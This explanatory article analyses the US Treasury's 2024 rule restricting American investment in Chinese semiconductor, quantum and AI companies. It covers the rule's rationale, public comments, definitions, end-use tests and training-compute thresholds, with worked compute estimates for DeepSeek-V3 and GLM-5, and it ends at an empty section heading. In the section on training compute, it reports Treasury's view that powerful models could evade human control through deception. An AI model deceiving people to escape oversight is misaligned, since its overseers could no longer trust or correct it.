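# Treasury's July 2024 proposed rule on US investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology

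## Why Treasury proposed the rule and what became of it

Outbound investment controls are a government's restrictions on what its own citizens and companies may invest in abroad. President Joe Biden began the US programme for China on 9 August 2023 by signing Executive Order 14105 (the 2023 order), which directed the Treasury Department to write the detailed rules. Treasury first set them out in full in June 2024, in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which appeared in the government's official journal on 5 July. Treasury proposed banning some American investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence, and requiring investors to report others. The rules took effect, with changes, on 2 January 2025. Congress wrote the programme into statute in December 2025, and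 Treasury proposed a much broader replacement in October 2026.

Treasury consulted twice on the original rule. It issued an advance notice outlining its plans on the day of the 2023 order, which drew 60 comment letters, many from business associations. The full proposal, open for comment until 4 August 2024, drew more than 40 letters. Treasury responded to them in the final rule, which it issued on 28 October 2024 and published on 15 November under the same title, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024).

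Export controls and inbound investment screening both predate the outbound programme. Export controls restrict the goods, software and technical knowledge that may leave the country, so an American firm may need a licence to ship an advanced chip to Shanghai. Inbound screening is done by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by Treasury, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses one at a time. Neither stops an American venture capital firm from buying a fifth of a Chinese chip designer, provided the firm hands over no controlled technology. Lawyers nickname the outbound programme "reverse CFIUS", as in Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), but the name is partly misleading because Treasury does not review each deal.

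### The argument for controlling money

Private companies now develop and finance much of the technology behind new weapons, intelligence and surveillance. Treasury saw a particular danger in China, where it believed the government directs companies to obtain such technology and compels them to share it with the military and security services. If that is right, a Chinese commercial chip company is a potential military supplier, whatever its founders intend.

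One commenter replied that this picture of China's government and businesses rests on misconceptions and lacks evidence. Treasury answered by citing the president's finding, in the 2023 order, that countries of concern pursue long-term strategies to advance such technologies. "Country of concern" is the order's term for a country whose companies the programme targets, at that point only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. In that answer, Treasury relied on the president's judgment and gave little evidence for it.

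The second premise is that American investors give Chinese companies more than money. Treasury argued that they also provide "intangible benefits": standing, help with management, access to markets and to networks of investors and skilled people, and an easier path to further finance. The case for the rule depends mostly on this premise, because China has plenty of capital of its own and banning investments that supplied only money would achieve little. The premise also shaped the rule's coverage. Treasury targeted investments likely to convey both money and these benefits, and exempted many that convey mostly money, such as purchases of publicly traded shares and index funds.

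Treasury argued that advances in chips, quantum technology and AI improve a country's computing, which helps its military design more sophisticated weapons and break codes, and that American investment can speed up those advances. It also said, in one sentence of its benefits analysis, that existing tools leave some cases uncovered, but it did not name one. This premise is still the easiest to accept, because an investor can buy shares in a company and then introduce it to customers without doing anything that export controls cover. The size of the effect is much harder to establish. Treasury called the benefit of protecting national security difficult to quantify, and said only that it expected the benefit to exceed the costs of compliance.

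Several commenters thought that investors from other countries would replace the Americans and supply money and know-how. They added that American venture firms would lose deals while checking whether the rule applied. If the commenters are right, the rule deprives American investors of returns without delaying China. Treasury conceded that it could hardly estimate how much of the lost American investment foreign investors would replace. It responded by pressing allies to build similar programmes, and the final rule lets the Treasury Secretary exempt certain deals involving countries that have taken their own measures. Allies have moved slowly. In January 2026 Skadden cited the European Union as an example of a partner that had begun considering a programme the year before. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* reports that Treasury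 officials still fear that European drug companies will remain free to draw on Chinese research while a wider American rule stops their US rivals from doing so.

### Two tiers and no licences

The 2023 order divides risky investments into two tiers. American investors may not make "prohibited transactions", in which the Chinese company's work poses a "particularly acute" threat to national security. They may make "notifiable transactions", in which the work "may contribute" to the threat, but must report them to Treasury within 30 days of completion. Nearly all covered quantum work falls under the ban, while some chip and AI work is banned and some is only notifiable, depending on technical criteria.

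Treasury kept the reporting tier, which some commenters wanted to remove, because it lacked precise data on American investment in these industries and wanted to see volumes and trends before deciding how the programme should develop. One commenter argued that a report does nothing about the threat. That is true of individual deals, since a reported investment still goes ahead.

Under the proposed rule, the investor must work out whether a deal is banned, reportable, excepted or outside the rule, and faces a penalty for getting it wrong. Treasury proposed no licensing system or case-by-case review. The only form of permission is a national interest exemption, which Treasury will not grant after a banned deal has closed.

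This arrangement explains why so many commenters asked for clarity. They wanted worked examples in the regulation itself, sample questionnaires for vetting a company, and a hotline. They also wanted advisory opinions, in which an agency tells an investor in advance how the rule applies to a particular deal. Treasury promised guidance on its website but declined to issue advisory opinions. It said that CFIUS does not offer them and that, given the complexity and volume of potential deals, they would be an inefficient use of Treasury's staff.

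Neither reason is strong. CFIUS reviews the deal itself, so the parties eventually get a definite answer. The same document also describes the expected volume of deals as "relatively modest". Congress later sided with the commenters and directed Treasury to create an advisory opinion procedure, although Skadden expects it to be narrow.

### The legal basis

The 2023 order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president act against an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad after declaring a national emergency. Biden declared one in the order and extended it in August 2024. IEEPA allows the president to regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Buying shares in a Chinese company easily fits that description.

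IEEPA does not let the president restrict the export of information, and one commenter argued that the rule does exactly that by targeting expertise and professional networks, which are among the intangible benefits Treasury had cited to justify it. Treasury replied that the rule regulates investments, not information, and that giving a Chinese company access to expertise or contacts is not in itself a covered transaction. That seems a good legal answer, but it concedes a gap in the policy, because help that Treasury considers dangerous when it comes with an investment stays outside the rule when it comes without one.

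The same commenter noted that the 2018 statute creating the post of Assistant Secretary for Investment Security requires the holder's duties to relate principally to CFIUS. Treasury replied that they still would, as measured by budget, staff and time. Another commenter urged Treasury to consider *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Treasury maintained that IEEPA grants the power "unambiguously", in which case Treasury would not need deference.

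The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires American agencies to publish a draft rule and invite comments before they finish it, but it exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Treasury claimed this exemption for both the proposal and the final rule. It took comments anyway because the 2023 order required it to.

### How many deals, and at what cost

To estimate the rule's reach, Treasury used PitchBook, a commercial database of private investment. For roughly 2021 to 2023, the database showed 180 US-based investors making about 318 investments in Chinese semiconductor, AI and quantum companies, an average of 106 investments and 60 investors a year. Treasury regarded these figures as a lower bound and doubled them to 212 investments and 120 investors a year. It assumed that each investment would require 10 hours to understand the rule, up to 40 hours of extra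 checks and 50 hours to prepare a report, at $221 to $290 an hour. This gave an estimated direct cost of $2.8 million to $6.1 million a year, or at most $29,000 per investment.

The doubling is the weak point because no data supported a factor of two in particular. Commenters noted that the PitchBook figures covered only equity investments, while the rule also covers other kinds of deal, some companies outside China, and investments by foreign companies that Americans control. The figures may also include deals the rule does not cover, because PitchBook's sector labels do not reflect the rule's technical criteria.

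One commenter put the true impact at at least ten times Treasury's figure but supplied no data. In the final rule, Treasury rejected that number but tripled the PitchBook average instead of doubling it, as it had before, and arrived at 318 deals and 180 investors a year. Because the average covered three years, these annual estimates equal the database's totals for the whole period. Treasury didn't change its hours or hourly rates, and the same calculation now gives a cost of about $4.2 million to $9.2 million a year.

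These totals leave out the returns that investors forgo. A commenter argued that some investors would abandon legal deals because of the actual or perceived cost of the rule. Treasury accepted that this might happen in a very small number of cases but called the cost nominal, reasoning that an investor who expected a much better return from a deal would pay for the checks. This reasoning doesn't cover an investor who has done the checks but remains unsure and fears a penalty.

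### Results so far

Investors have filed far fewer notifications than estimated. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October 2026, reports approximately 100 notifications in about 21 months, all for investments in chips or AI. That is fewer than 60 a year, compared with the final rule's estimate of 318 and the raw PitchBook average of 106. Some shortfall was inevitable because Treasury had assumed, when estimating costs, that every deal would be reportable. The ban removes some deals, investors may have lost interest in others, and some may have gone unreported, but the count alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Treasury wrote that it had been monitoring investments that appeared to be either prohibited or unreported.

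Treasury announced its first penalty on 7 October 2026, a $200,000 fine against the American company Amidi for failing to report an investment less than half that size. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi had put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai developer of AI for robots, in April 2025. The fine dates from July 2026, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* (2026). The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, so the fine for not reporting a small investment can exceed the investment. The fixed sum was $368,136 when Treasury issued the final rule.

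### The COINS Act and the 2026 proposal

On 18 December 2025 Congress enacted the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) as part of the annual defence act. According to the law firm Steptoe, its purpose is largely to give the programme its own statutory basis. This makes the programme harder to end, because a president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

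The act also widens the programme. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) lists the added countries as Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, the last only for as long as Nicolás Maduro's government ruled it. *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) explains that the act adds high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the three original sectors and lets the Secretary add more. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the work. According to Skadden, Treasury's budget request at the time was under $10 million, with seven new staff.

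None of this took effect immediately. The act lets Treasury "amend, terminate, supersede, revoke, or streamline" the existing rule (quoted in Covington, 2025), which applies until Treasury does so.

Treasury issued a draft replacement for the rule on 22 October 2026. The draft would ban all investment in covered companies that develop any AI system, which it renames a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). It would also add biotechnology and ban otherwise reportable investments in companies on the 1260H list, the Pentagon's register of Chinese military companies. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the new rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and exclude many financial investments, including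 stock purchases.

The AI ban reverses Treasury's 2024 decision not to cover the whole AI sector, which it had considered but expected to have a significantly greater economic impact on investors and the American economy. Rhodium Group attributes the change to AI advancing too quickly for any single measure, including the amount of computation used in training, to distinguish advanced models from the rest. Comments on the draft are due by 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final version by 13 March 2027.

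## Which investors, companies and deals were covered

The current 2024 rule covers a deal when a US person makes one of six kinds of investment in a "covered foreign person" and knows, or should know, it is doing so. A covered foreign person is, roughly, a Chinese company doing listed work on chips, quantum technology or AI, or a company closely tied to one. Commenters contested nearly every part of that test, and Treasury responded in the final rule without naming them. Treasury's October 2026 draft reused some of the rule's definitions, so they may outlast the rule.

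### American investors

A US person is a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, an entity organised under American law (including its foreign branches), or anyone physically in the United States. The American subsidiary of a Japanese bank is therefore a US person, but its parent in Tokyo is not. A foreign company's employee in New York is a US person, but that doesn't make the company one.

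Some commenters objected to defining everyone on American soil as a "U.S. person", because a foreign investor who signed papers while passing through the country would come under the rule. The U.S. Department of the Treasury kept the definition unchanged. It replied that the 2023 order uses the same words, and that foreigners in the United States gain knowledge and contacts that could help a Chinese company. It expected the problem to arise rarely for travellers, who could avoid it by planning. That is a fair answer for travellers, but a Chinese citizen working in California on a visa can't avoid the definition that way. Such a person counts as both American and Chinese under the rule, an overlap Treasury had asked about in the proposal.

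### Chinese companies and their parents

Treasury's proposed rule used the term "person of a country of concern" for a Chinese individual or organisation. The term covered Chinese citizens and permanent residents who were neither US citizens nor US permanent residents, the Chinese government and bodies it controlled, and companies that were incorporated or headquartered in China or had their main place of business there. It also covered any company, anywhere, in which such persons together held at least 50 percent of the votes, the board's voting power or the equity.

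In one of Treasury's examples, six Chinese citizens each own 10 percent of a company based outside China. Together they own 60 percent, so the company counts as Chinese. If that company holds 60 percent of the board votes of a second foreign company, the second counts as Chinese too. The test applies separately at each level, so two successive 50 percent equity stakes are enough, even though the Chinese owners' indirect share of the second company is only 25 percent.

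A Chinese company becomes a covered foreign person if it does any of the listed kinds of work (covered activities). It also becomes one if it enters a joint venture with a US person and the venture does such work, even if the company does none itself.

The third way a company can be covered is through ownership, even if it is not Chinese itself. Treasury included this because investors often buy into a parent or holding company instead of the business doing the work. A parent is covered if it holds an interest, such as shares, votes, a board seat or control by contract, in a Chinese company engaged in a covered activity, and if more than half of its revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses is attributable to such companies.

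Treasury's Examples 5 and 6 show how to add up the shares. In the first, Company J owns 10 percent of each of two covered Chinese companies, K and L. K accounts for 30 percent of J's net income and L for 21 percent. The total is 51 percent, so J is a covered foreign person. In the second example, K accounts for 30 percent of J's capital expenditure and none of its net income, while L accounts for 21 percent of net income. An investor may not add shares of different measures, and neither measure alone passes 50 percent, so J is not covered.

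One commenter wanted Treasury to delete this test, fearing it would cover American companies with large sales or licensing relationships in China. Treasury replied that trade alone is unlikely to meet the test, because the company must also hold an interest in its Chinese partner. Others proposed ignoring ownership stakes below 10 or 25 percent. Treasury refused, because a parent can depend heavily on a company in which it holds only a small stake. It also kept the two spending measures, because a young company building expensive technology may have no revenue for years.

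Treasury made the calculation easier in the final rule. A Chinese company's contribution to a financial measure counts only if it is at least $50,000. If J's net income were $100,000, the $30,000 from K and the $21,000 from L would not count, and J would not be covered. If J's net income were $1 million, the same percentages would come to $300,000 and $210,000, and both would count. Treasury also excluded interests that a US person could hold under the exception for publicly traded securities and funds. Where no financial statement exists, investors can use an independent appraisal or, if that isn't available, a good-faith estimate.

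A harder objection concerned parent companies below the 50 percent threshold. Because the rule also covers indirect investments, one commenter pointed out, buying into a multinational could count as an indirect investment in a Chinese subsidiary that supplied 1 percent of its revenue. That would make the 50 percent test meaningless. Treasury declined to grant a blanket exclusion for such cases. It said that an indirect deal includes using an intermediary to make an investment that the rule would cover if made directly. An ordinary purchase of shares in a multinational hardly fits that description, but Treasury could easily have made this explicit.

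### No list and no minimum

Treasury refused, in both the proposal and the final rule, to publish a list of covered companies, which could have saved investors much of this work. It argued that a list would go out of date, miss young companies unknown to the government, and encourage companies on it to restructure. A list could also mislead investors, because an American may be free to buy a few publicly traded shares in a covered company but not a controlling stake.

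These are good reasons against making a list the sole test, but they are weaker against one commenter's suggestion of a list that would supplement investors' own checks. Treasury's main reply was that investors might assume unlisted companies were safe and skip the checks. It could have addressed this risk by stating that a company's absence from the list would be no defence.

Several commenters also asked for a minimum level of activity, so that a large company with one small chip project would not be covered. Treasury decided in the final rule that any amount of covered work is enough. A project's share of a company's business is a poor measure of its military importance, and, as the intangible-benefits argument implies, an investor's help can't easily be confined to the harmless parts of a company. The commenter who raised the problem offered no workable way to draw the line.

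The company must be doing the work at the time of the deal to be covered, but pausing the work during fundraising and resuming it afterwards does not exempt the company. If employees did the work without the company's knowledge, Treasury accepts that the investor may have had no reason to know about it either.

### Six kinds of deal

The rule covers the following transactions:

- buying shares, or an interest that can turn into shares, such as a convertible loan;
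- lending on terms that resemble ownership, such as a share of profits or the right to appoint directors;
- converting an interest of the first kind into shares;
- acquiring, leasing or developing land, factories or other assets in China that will create a covered company or bring an existing Chinese company into covered work;
- entering a joint venture, anywhere, with a Chinese partner to do covered work;
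- investing as a limited partner in a non-American fund that then makes a covered investment.

The proposed rule would cover only the listed types of deal. Commenters on the advance notice had asked for explicit exclusions for university research, sales of goods, patent licensing and payment processing, but Treasury thought them unnecessary because none of these activities is on the list. The rule would, however, cover a bank's purchase of a Chinese company's shares for resale in the company's initial public offering, because the bank supplies contacts and prestige as well as money.

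The purchase of a factory or land can be covered because of the investor's purpose alone. In Treasury's example, an American buys a Chinese plant that does no covered work, after studying how to refit it for such work and borrowing against the expected income. The purchase is covered on the day it happens, even if the plant is never refitted. The proposal used the word "intent", and commenters asked how anyone would prove it. Treasury changed the word to "plans" and named the evidence it would look at, including business plans, presentations to investors and letters to the relevant government.

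Convertible interests posed a problem because a company's work could change before the investor converted. Suppose an American lends to a Chinese software company that does no covered work, with the right to convert the loan into shares later. If the company begins developing AI for the military two years later, converting the loan would be a banned transaction. One commenter asked for a safe harbour (a guarantee against penalties) for lenders who did not know of such plans when they lent. In the final rule, Treasury exempted only interests acquired before 2 January 2025 and suggested that later investors obtain promises about the company's future work.

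Treasury treated other investors in the same position more leniently. An American who had bought shares in that company could keep them. A lender that had taken shares as collateral could seize them on default if it did not know when it made the loan that the company was covered. This difference is hard to justify. Treasury defended its rule for conversions by saying that a new shareholder has the opportunity and incentive to help the company, but the same is true of a lender that seizes shares.

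### What the investor must know

Under the proposal, an investor "knows" a fact if they actually know it, are aware of a high probability that it is true, or have reason to know it. Treasury took this wording largely from US export control rules. "Reason to know" matters most in practice because it covers whatever the investor could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry".

In judging an inquiry, Treasury would consider factors including the questions the investor asked, the contractual promises it sought, its use of public and commercial databases, any deliberate avoidance of information, and warning signs such as evasive answers. An investor who makes a proper inquiry and still misses the crucial fact has not made a covered transaction. The same is true of an investor who makes no inquiry if the company turns out not to be covered.

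An American fund might want to buy 10% of a Shanghai start-up that sells image-recognition software, but the founders won't name their customers or sign a warranty that the software has no military or surveillance use. A commenter argued that refusing a warranty should not by itself count as a warning sign. Treasury declined to say so in the final rule, adding only that it would judge each inquiry on the "totality of relevant facts and circumstances".

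The fund must therefore look for information elsewhere. If a commercial database shows a contract with a Chinese intelligence agency, the fund has reason to know. If the search finds nothing, the fund has a reasonable defence, but the founders' silence still counts against the fund. Treasury advises asking for warranties when information is hard to obtain, but the founders have refused to give them. A cautious fund would decline to invest, even if the start-up sold only to supermarkets.

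Commenters asked Treasury for a safe harbour for investors who completed specified steps or relied in good faith on a company's answers. They pointed out that much public information is not in English and that venture capital deals move quickly. Treasury refused to set fixed steps because deals vary too much, but said that investors need not find every public document and generally need not investigate people who are not parties to the deal. Treasury was clearly right to reject a separate proposal to judge investors only on information they already held, because it would have rewarded them for not asking questions. A safe harbour for investors who did ask would not have had that flaw. By October 2026, Treasury had answered more than 50 frequently asked questions about the programme.

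### Foreign subsidiaries and American executives

A US person could easily avoid the rule by investing through a foreign company, so Treasury extended some duties to "controlled foreign entities". A foreign entity counts as controlled if a US person holds more than 50 percent of its votes or of its board's voting power, or is its general partner or managing member. An investment fund also counts if its investment adviser is a US person.

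The proposal calculates an American's control of a foreign company differently from Chinese ownership. If an American holds a majority of foreign company E and 10 percent of company F, and E holds 41 percent of F, the American is treated as holding 51 percent of F and controls both. An investor with less than a majority of the first company multiplies the two percentages instead. In another of the proposal's examples, a 49 percent stake in a company that owns 30 percent of another counts as 14.7 percent of the second company, well short of control.

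The American parent must report notifiable deals by an entity it controls as if they were its own. Treasury fined Amidi for breaching this duty. The parent must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop the entity's banned deals, with evidence such as compliance agreements, staff training, internal controls and audits. One commenter called "all" unachievable and wanted it deleted, and another wanted to allow these deals if the parent reported them. Treasury rejected both changes. The second would have let Americans make banned deals through a subsidiary.

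Under a separate ban, Americans who work for foreign companies that no American controls may not "knowingly direct" a deal that would be banned for a US person. In Treasury's example, an American senior executive at a foreign company would break the rule by voting to buy shares in a private Chinese developer of a quantum computer, knowing that an American could not buy them. If the executive recused themselves instead, there would be no violation, and the company could still buy the shares.

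The carve-out makes sense if the rule aims to keep American expertise out of the deal, since it can't keep out a foreign company's money. Commenters feared that the ban would shut Americans out of senior jobs abroad. In the final rule, Treasury removed "senior advisors" and limited the ban to officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities. The ban still covers people who decide as part of a group, so an American director can break the rule by casting one vote among many. It does not cover notifiable deals.

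### Reports and penalties

Investors must report a notifiable deal within 30 days of completion. The report must include the deal's value and commercial purpose, the investor's resulting stake, and the Chinese company's owners and managers, its work covered by the rule and the known users of its products. The investor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Treasury set the deadline after completion because commenters on the advance notice had warned that earlier filing could delay deals.

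An investor who discovers after completion that a deal was covered must report it within 30 days of the discovery, even if the deal was banned. The report must explain why the investor didn't know earlier, though Treasury can still conclude that the investor did know. Each later funding round needs its own report. One commenter asked Treasury to exempt later rounds unless something material had changed, but Treasury wanted to see the full volume of investment and offered only to explore letting investors reuse information from earlier filings.

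Treasury can impose the fines that IEEPA allows, refer suspected crimes to the Attorney General, and force an investor to sell a banned investment. It treats voluntary disclosure of a violation as a mitigating factor. In 2024, Congress extended the time limit for pursuing IEEPA violations from five years to ten, so a deal made in 2025 could still bring a penalty in 2035. Under the 2026 proposal, the existing rules would still govern deals made while those rules were in force.

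### Exceptions and limited partners

The proposal exempted investments in securities traded on exchanges in any country and in registered funds, including mutual funds and index funds. Americans would lose these exemptions if they gained rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders, which include the right to buy more shares to avoid dilution.

The proposal also exempted buyouts of all of a company's Chinese owners, provided the company was no longer covered afterwards, and payments on capital commitments that were binding before 9 August 2023. Another exception allowed an American parent to fund its existing foreign subsidiary. In the final rule, Treasury made clear that the parent could fund the subsidiary's ongoing covered work but not new covered work. Treasury also added an exception for employees paid in shares or stock options, after commenters warned that the rule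 would otherwise apply to them.

Limited partners supply a fund's money but don't choose its investments. The rule covers them only if the fund is not American, they know when they invest that the fund will probably invest in Chinese companies in the three sectors, and it later makes a covered investment. An American fund is a US person, so it must comply with the rule itself.

The proposal offered two alternative exceptions. Suppose an American pension fund commits $5 million to a $100 million Cayman Islands fund that plans to back Chinese AI companies. Under Alternate 1, the pension fund must have no influence over the Cayman fund's decisions or the companies it backs, and its commitment must not exceed 50 percent of the Cayman fund's assets. The $5 million commitment is well within that limit, which here is $50 million. Above the limit, the pension fund would need a binding promise that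 the Cayman fund would not use the pension fund's capital for banned deals.

Alternate 2 has one condition, a commitment of no more than $1 million, which the pension fund doesn't meet. If the manager then makes a notifiable investment, the pension fund must report it within 30 days of the manager's purchase. If the manager makes a banned investment, the pension fund has broken the law because of a decision the manager made, perhaps a year or more after the pension fund committed its money.

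Treasury thought larger commitments bring prestige that a Chinese company could use to raise more money, and that a dollar limit would be easier to follow. Alternate 1 fits Treasury's theory better, because an investor's influence over a fund depends on its rights and its share of the money. A $2 million commitment is two-thirds of a $3 million fund but 0.2% of a $1 billion one.

The final rule nevertheless uses a dollar limit, raised to $2 million, but it also exempts a limited partner of any size that obtains a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use its capital for banned or notifiable deals, as applicable. The pension fund's $5 million is over the limit, so it needs that assurance to be exempt. Two commenters had asked that limited partners be allowed to rely on assurances from fund managers. The rule largely grants their request, though this helps only investors with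 enough bargaining power to get the assurance.

The $50,000 minimum that Wiseman and Tang reported in the 2026 proposal applies to the investment itself, whereas the $50,000 figure in the 2024 rule only simplifies the test for parent companies. The proposed minimum would not have exempted Amidi's investment, which was larger.

An investor can ask the Treasury Secretary for a national interest exemption for a deal that no exception covers. The Secretary may consider supply chains, defence production and American technological leadership, and Treasury expects to grant exemptions only in exceptional circumstances. Treasury referred commenters who wanted a regular licensing system to this process instead. An exemption has little obvious use for notifiable deals, because an applicant may have to give Treasury much of the information that a report would contain. Treasury asked in the proposal when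 an investor would want an exemption for such a deal.

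## AI systems: end uses and training compute

The 2024 rule covers Chinese AI companies only if they develop AI for certain sensitive uses or train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Treasury wanted to cover AI with military, intelligence or surveillance value while leaving out software made only for consumers and civilian businesses. Many of the comments on AI were about whether these two tests would do that.

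### What counts as developing an AI system

Treasury took its definition of an AI system from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 AI safety order, after commenters asked it to use the same terms as other government programmes. The definition covers a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The system must use data to perceive an environment, turn what it perceives into a model through automated or statistical analysis, and use the model to classify, predict, recommend or decide. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the definition remained in effect because Treasury had written it out in the regulation.

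The definition also includes any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on such a system. A supermarket's stock-control app that sends questions to a language model therefore counts as an AI system. The word "develop" is the main limit on the rule's scope.

The proposal defined "develop" as engaging in any stage before serial production, such as design, research or prototype testing, and included any "modification". One commenter asked Treasury to exclude companies that only configure or test technology they have bought for their own use, and in the final rule Treasury changed the wording to "substantive modification". This includes improving or repurposing another company's model or removing its safeguards, but not routine maintenance.

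Treasury also added two notes, which appear in WilmerHale's (2024) comparison of the proposed and final texts. Under one, a company that builds a product on another firm's model is covered only if it does development work on the model itself. The maker of the stock-control app, for example, is not covered if it uses the language model unchanged.

The other note exempts a company that fine-tunes another firm's model (trains it further, usually on a smaller set of data) strictly for internal, non-commercial use. The exemption does not cover military, intelligence or mass-surveillance uses, or digital forensics, robot control or penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses). A Chinese bank can therefore fine-tune a model to defend its own network without becoming a covered company, but it loses the exemption if it sells the result to other banks.

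### The end-use test

The proposed rule would bar Americans from investing in a Chinese company that develops an AI system designed exclusively for, or intended for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Military uses include identifying targets, simulating combat, designing weapons and managing logistics. Americans could invest, but would have to report it, if the system is designed for such uses but not exclusively, or is intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots.

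Commenters found these distinctions hard to apply. Treasury explained that a system is "designed" for a use if its developers had that potential use in mind, while a company can "intend" a use even if it did not build the system specifically for that use.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou sells software that recognises people in camera footage. Shops use it to spot known shoplifters, and the police use it to follow people across the city. If the company supplies the police for that purpose, it intends a mass-surveillance use, and an American may not buy a stake in it, even though the company did not design the software exclusively for surveillance.

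If the company built in city-wide tracking with the police in mind as possible customers, but sells only to shops and has no plans to approach the police, an investment in it would be reportable. If the company designed the software only for shops, and a police force bought a copy through a reseller without the company's knowledge, the end-use test would not apply.

The difference between a banned investment and a reportable one is small here, because few companies design a surveillance feature without intending it to be used for surveillance. The example also depends on the meaning of "mass surveillance", which Treasury did not define. Following people across a city fits the ordinary meaning, but searching one station's recordings after a robbery probably doesn't. Software intended for that search might still be reportable as a digital forensics tool.

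Commenters feared that the proposal would treat any product with image recognition or location tracking as a surveillance system. Treasury reworded the text to clarify that these features are only examples of what could contribute to mass surveillance. It suggested that investors look at a developer's funding, customers, training data and test results, and at how much it has customised the model. In the Hangzhou case, a contract with the city police would matter much more than the software's ability to recognise faces.

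One commenter proposed replacing "designed to be used" with "may be used" in the reporting requirement. That change would have spared investors from judging a developer's intentions, but it would have made almost any capable vision or language system reportable. A few others wanted Treasury to drop the end-use test and rely on technical criteria alone. Treasury was right to refuse, because a targeting system for a small drone may need very little computation to train.

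Several commenters on the cybersecurity category asked Treasury to distinguish tools that attack networks from tools that protect them. Treasury responded with the exemption for in-house fine-tuning, which only partly addresses this request. The proposed rule would still cover a Chinese company that develops AI to protect hospitals' networks and sells it to the hospitals.

Commenters also asked for exemptions for medical robots and cars. Treasury considered leaving out robots used in direct patient care and those with little autonomy, but decided that such exemptions would hide deals in technology that also has military uses. That is a reasonable argument for a reporting requirement, which still lets the investment go ahead. However, Rhodium Group points out that Treasury did not define "control of robotic systems". On a plain reading, the phrase includes a robot vacuum cleaner. Noematrix,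 the company in Treasury's first penalty case, develops AI for robots.

### Why Treasury counted operations

The end-use test works poorly for general-purpose models. A chatbot's developer may intend no military use, but an army could use the model to analyse intelligence or write software for cyberattacks. Commenters on the advance notice recommended using technical criteria to cover frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

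Treasury proposed to use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. It argued that powerful models could help people design chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable offensive cyber operations, and evade human control through deception. They could also make military decisions faster and more accurate. Compute doesn't directly measure any of these abilities, but using it can sometimes spare an investor from judging a developer's intentions.

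The proposal offered three possible training-compute thresholds for the ban and three for the reporting requirement. For each pairing, the table shows how wide a range of models would have been subject to reporting but not to the ban.

| | Report above 10^23 | Report above 10^24 | Report above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban above 10^24** | Tenfold range | None | None |
| **Ban above 10^25** | Hundredfold range | Tenfold range | None |
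| **Ban above 10^26** | Thousandfold range | Hundredfold range | Tenfold range |

In three of the nine pairings, the ban starts at or below the reporting level, so compute alone would never make a deal reportable. Treasury probably did not mean to choose any of these three, because it wrote that it would "potentially" set the reporting level below the ban.

Treasury proposed a separate ban for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The ban would start at either 10^23 or 10^24 operations, because Treasury thought such models could help design biological weapons even at these lower levels. Treasury also asked whether a reporting requirement would be better than a ban.

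An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. Ten thousand H100s would reach 10^23 operations in about seven hours, 10^25 in 29 days and 10^26 in more than nine months.

### Estimating a model's compute

Researchers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

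The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, a week before the rule took effect. The company reported that the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Of the proposal's three general thresholds for banning investment, only the lowest, 10^24 operations, would have covered DeepSeek-V3. An investor who mistakenly calculated its training compute from all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times too high, and would conclude that two of the three thresholds covered it.

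The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and reported that it has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. This gives about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly twice the figure for DeepSeek-V3 but below 10^25. Both estimates cover only the main training run. The true totals are higher because developers now also use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what works.

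DeepSeek and Z.ai published the numbers needed for this calculation, but a private start-up does not have to. Treasury asked in the proposal how an investor would determine the compute used to train a Chinese company's model. The investor can ask for the parameter and token counts, or for the number of chips and how long they ran, but will usually have to trust the company's reply. The knowledge standard gives more protection to an investor whom the company deceives than to one whose questions the company refuses to answer.

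### The levels in the final rule

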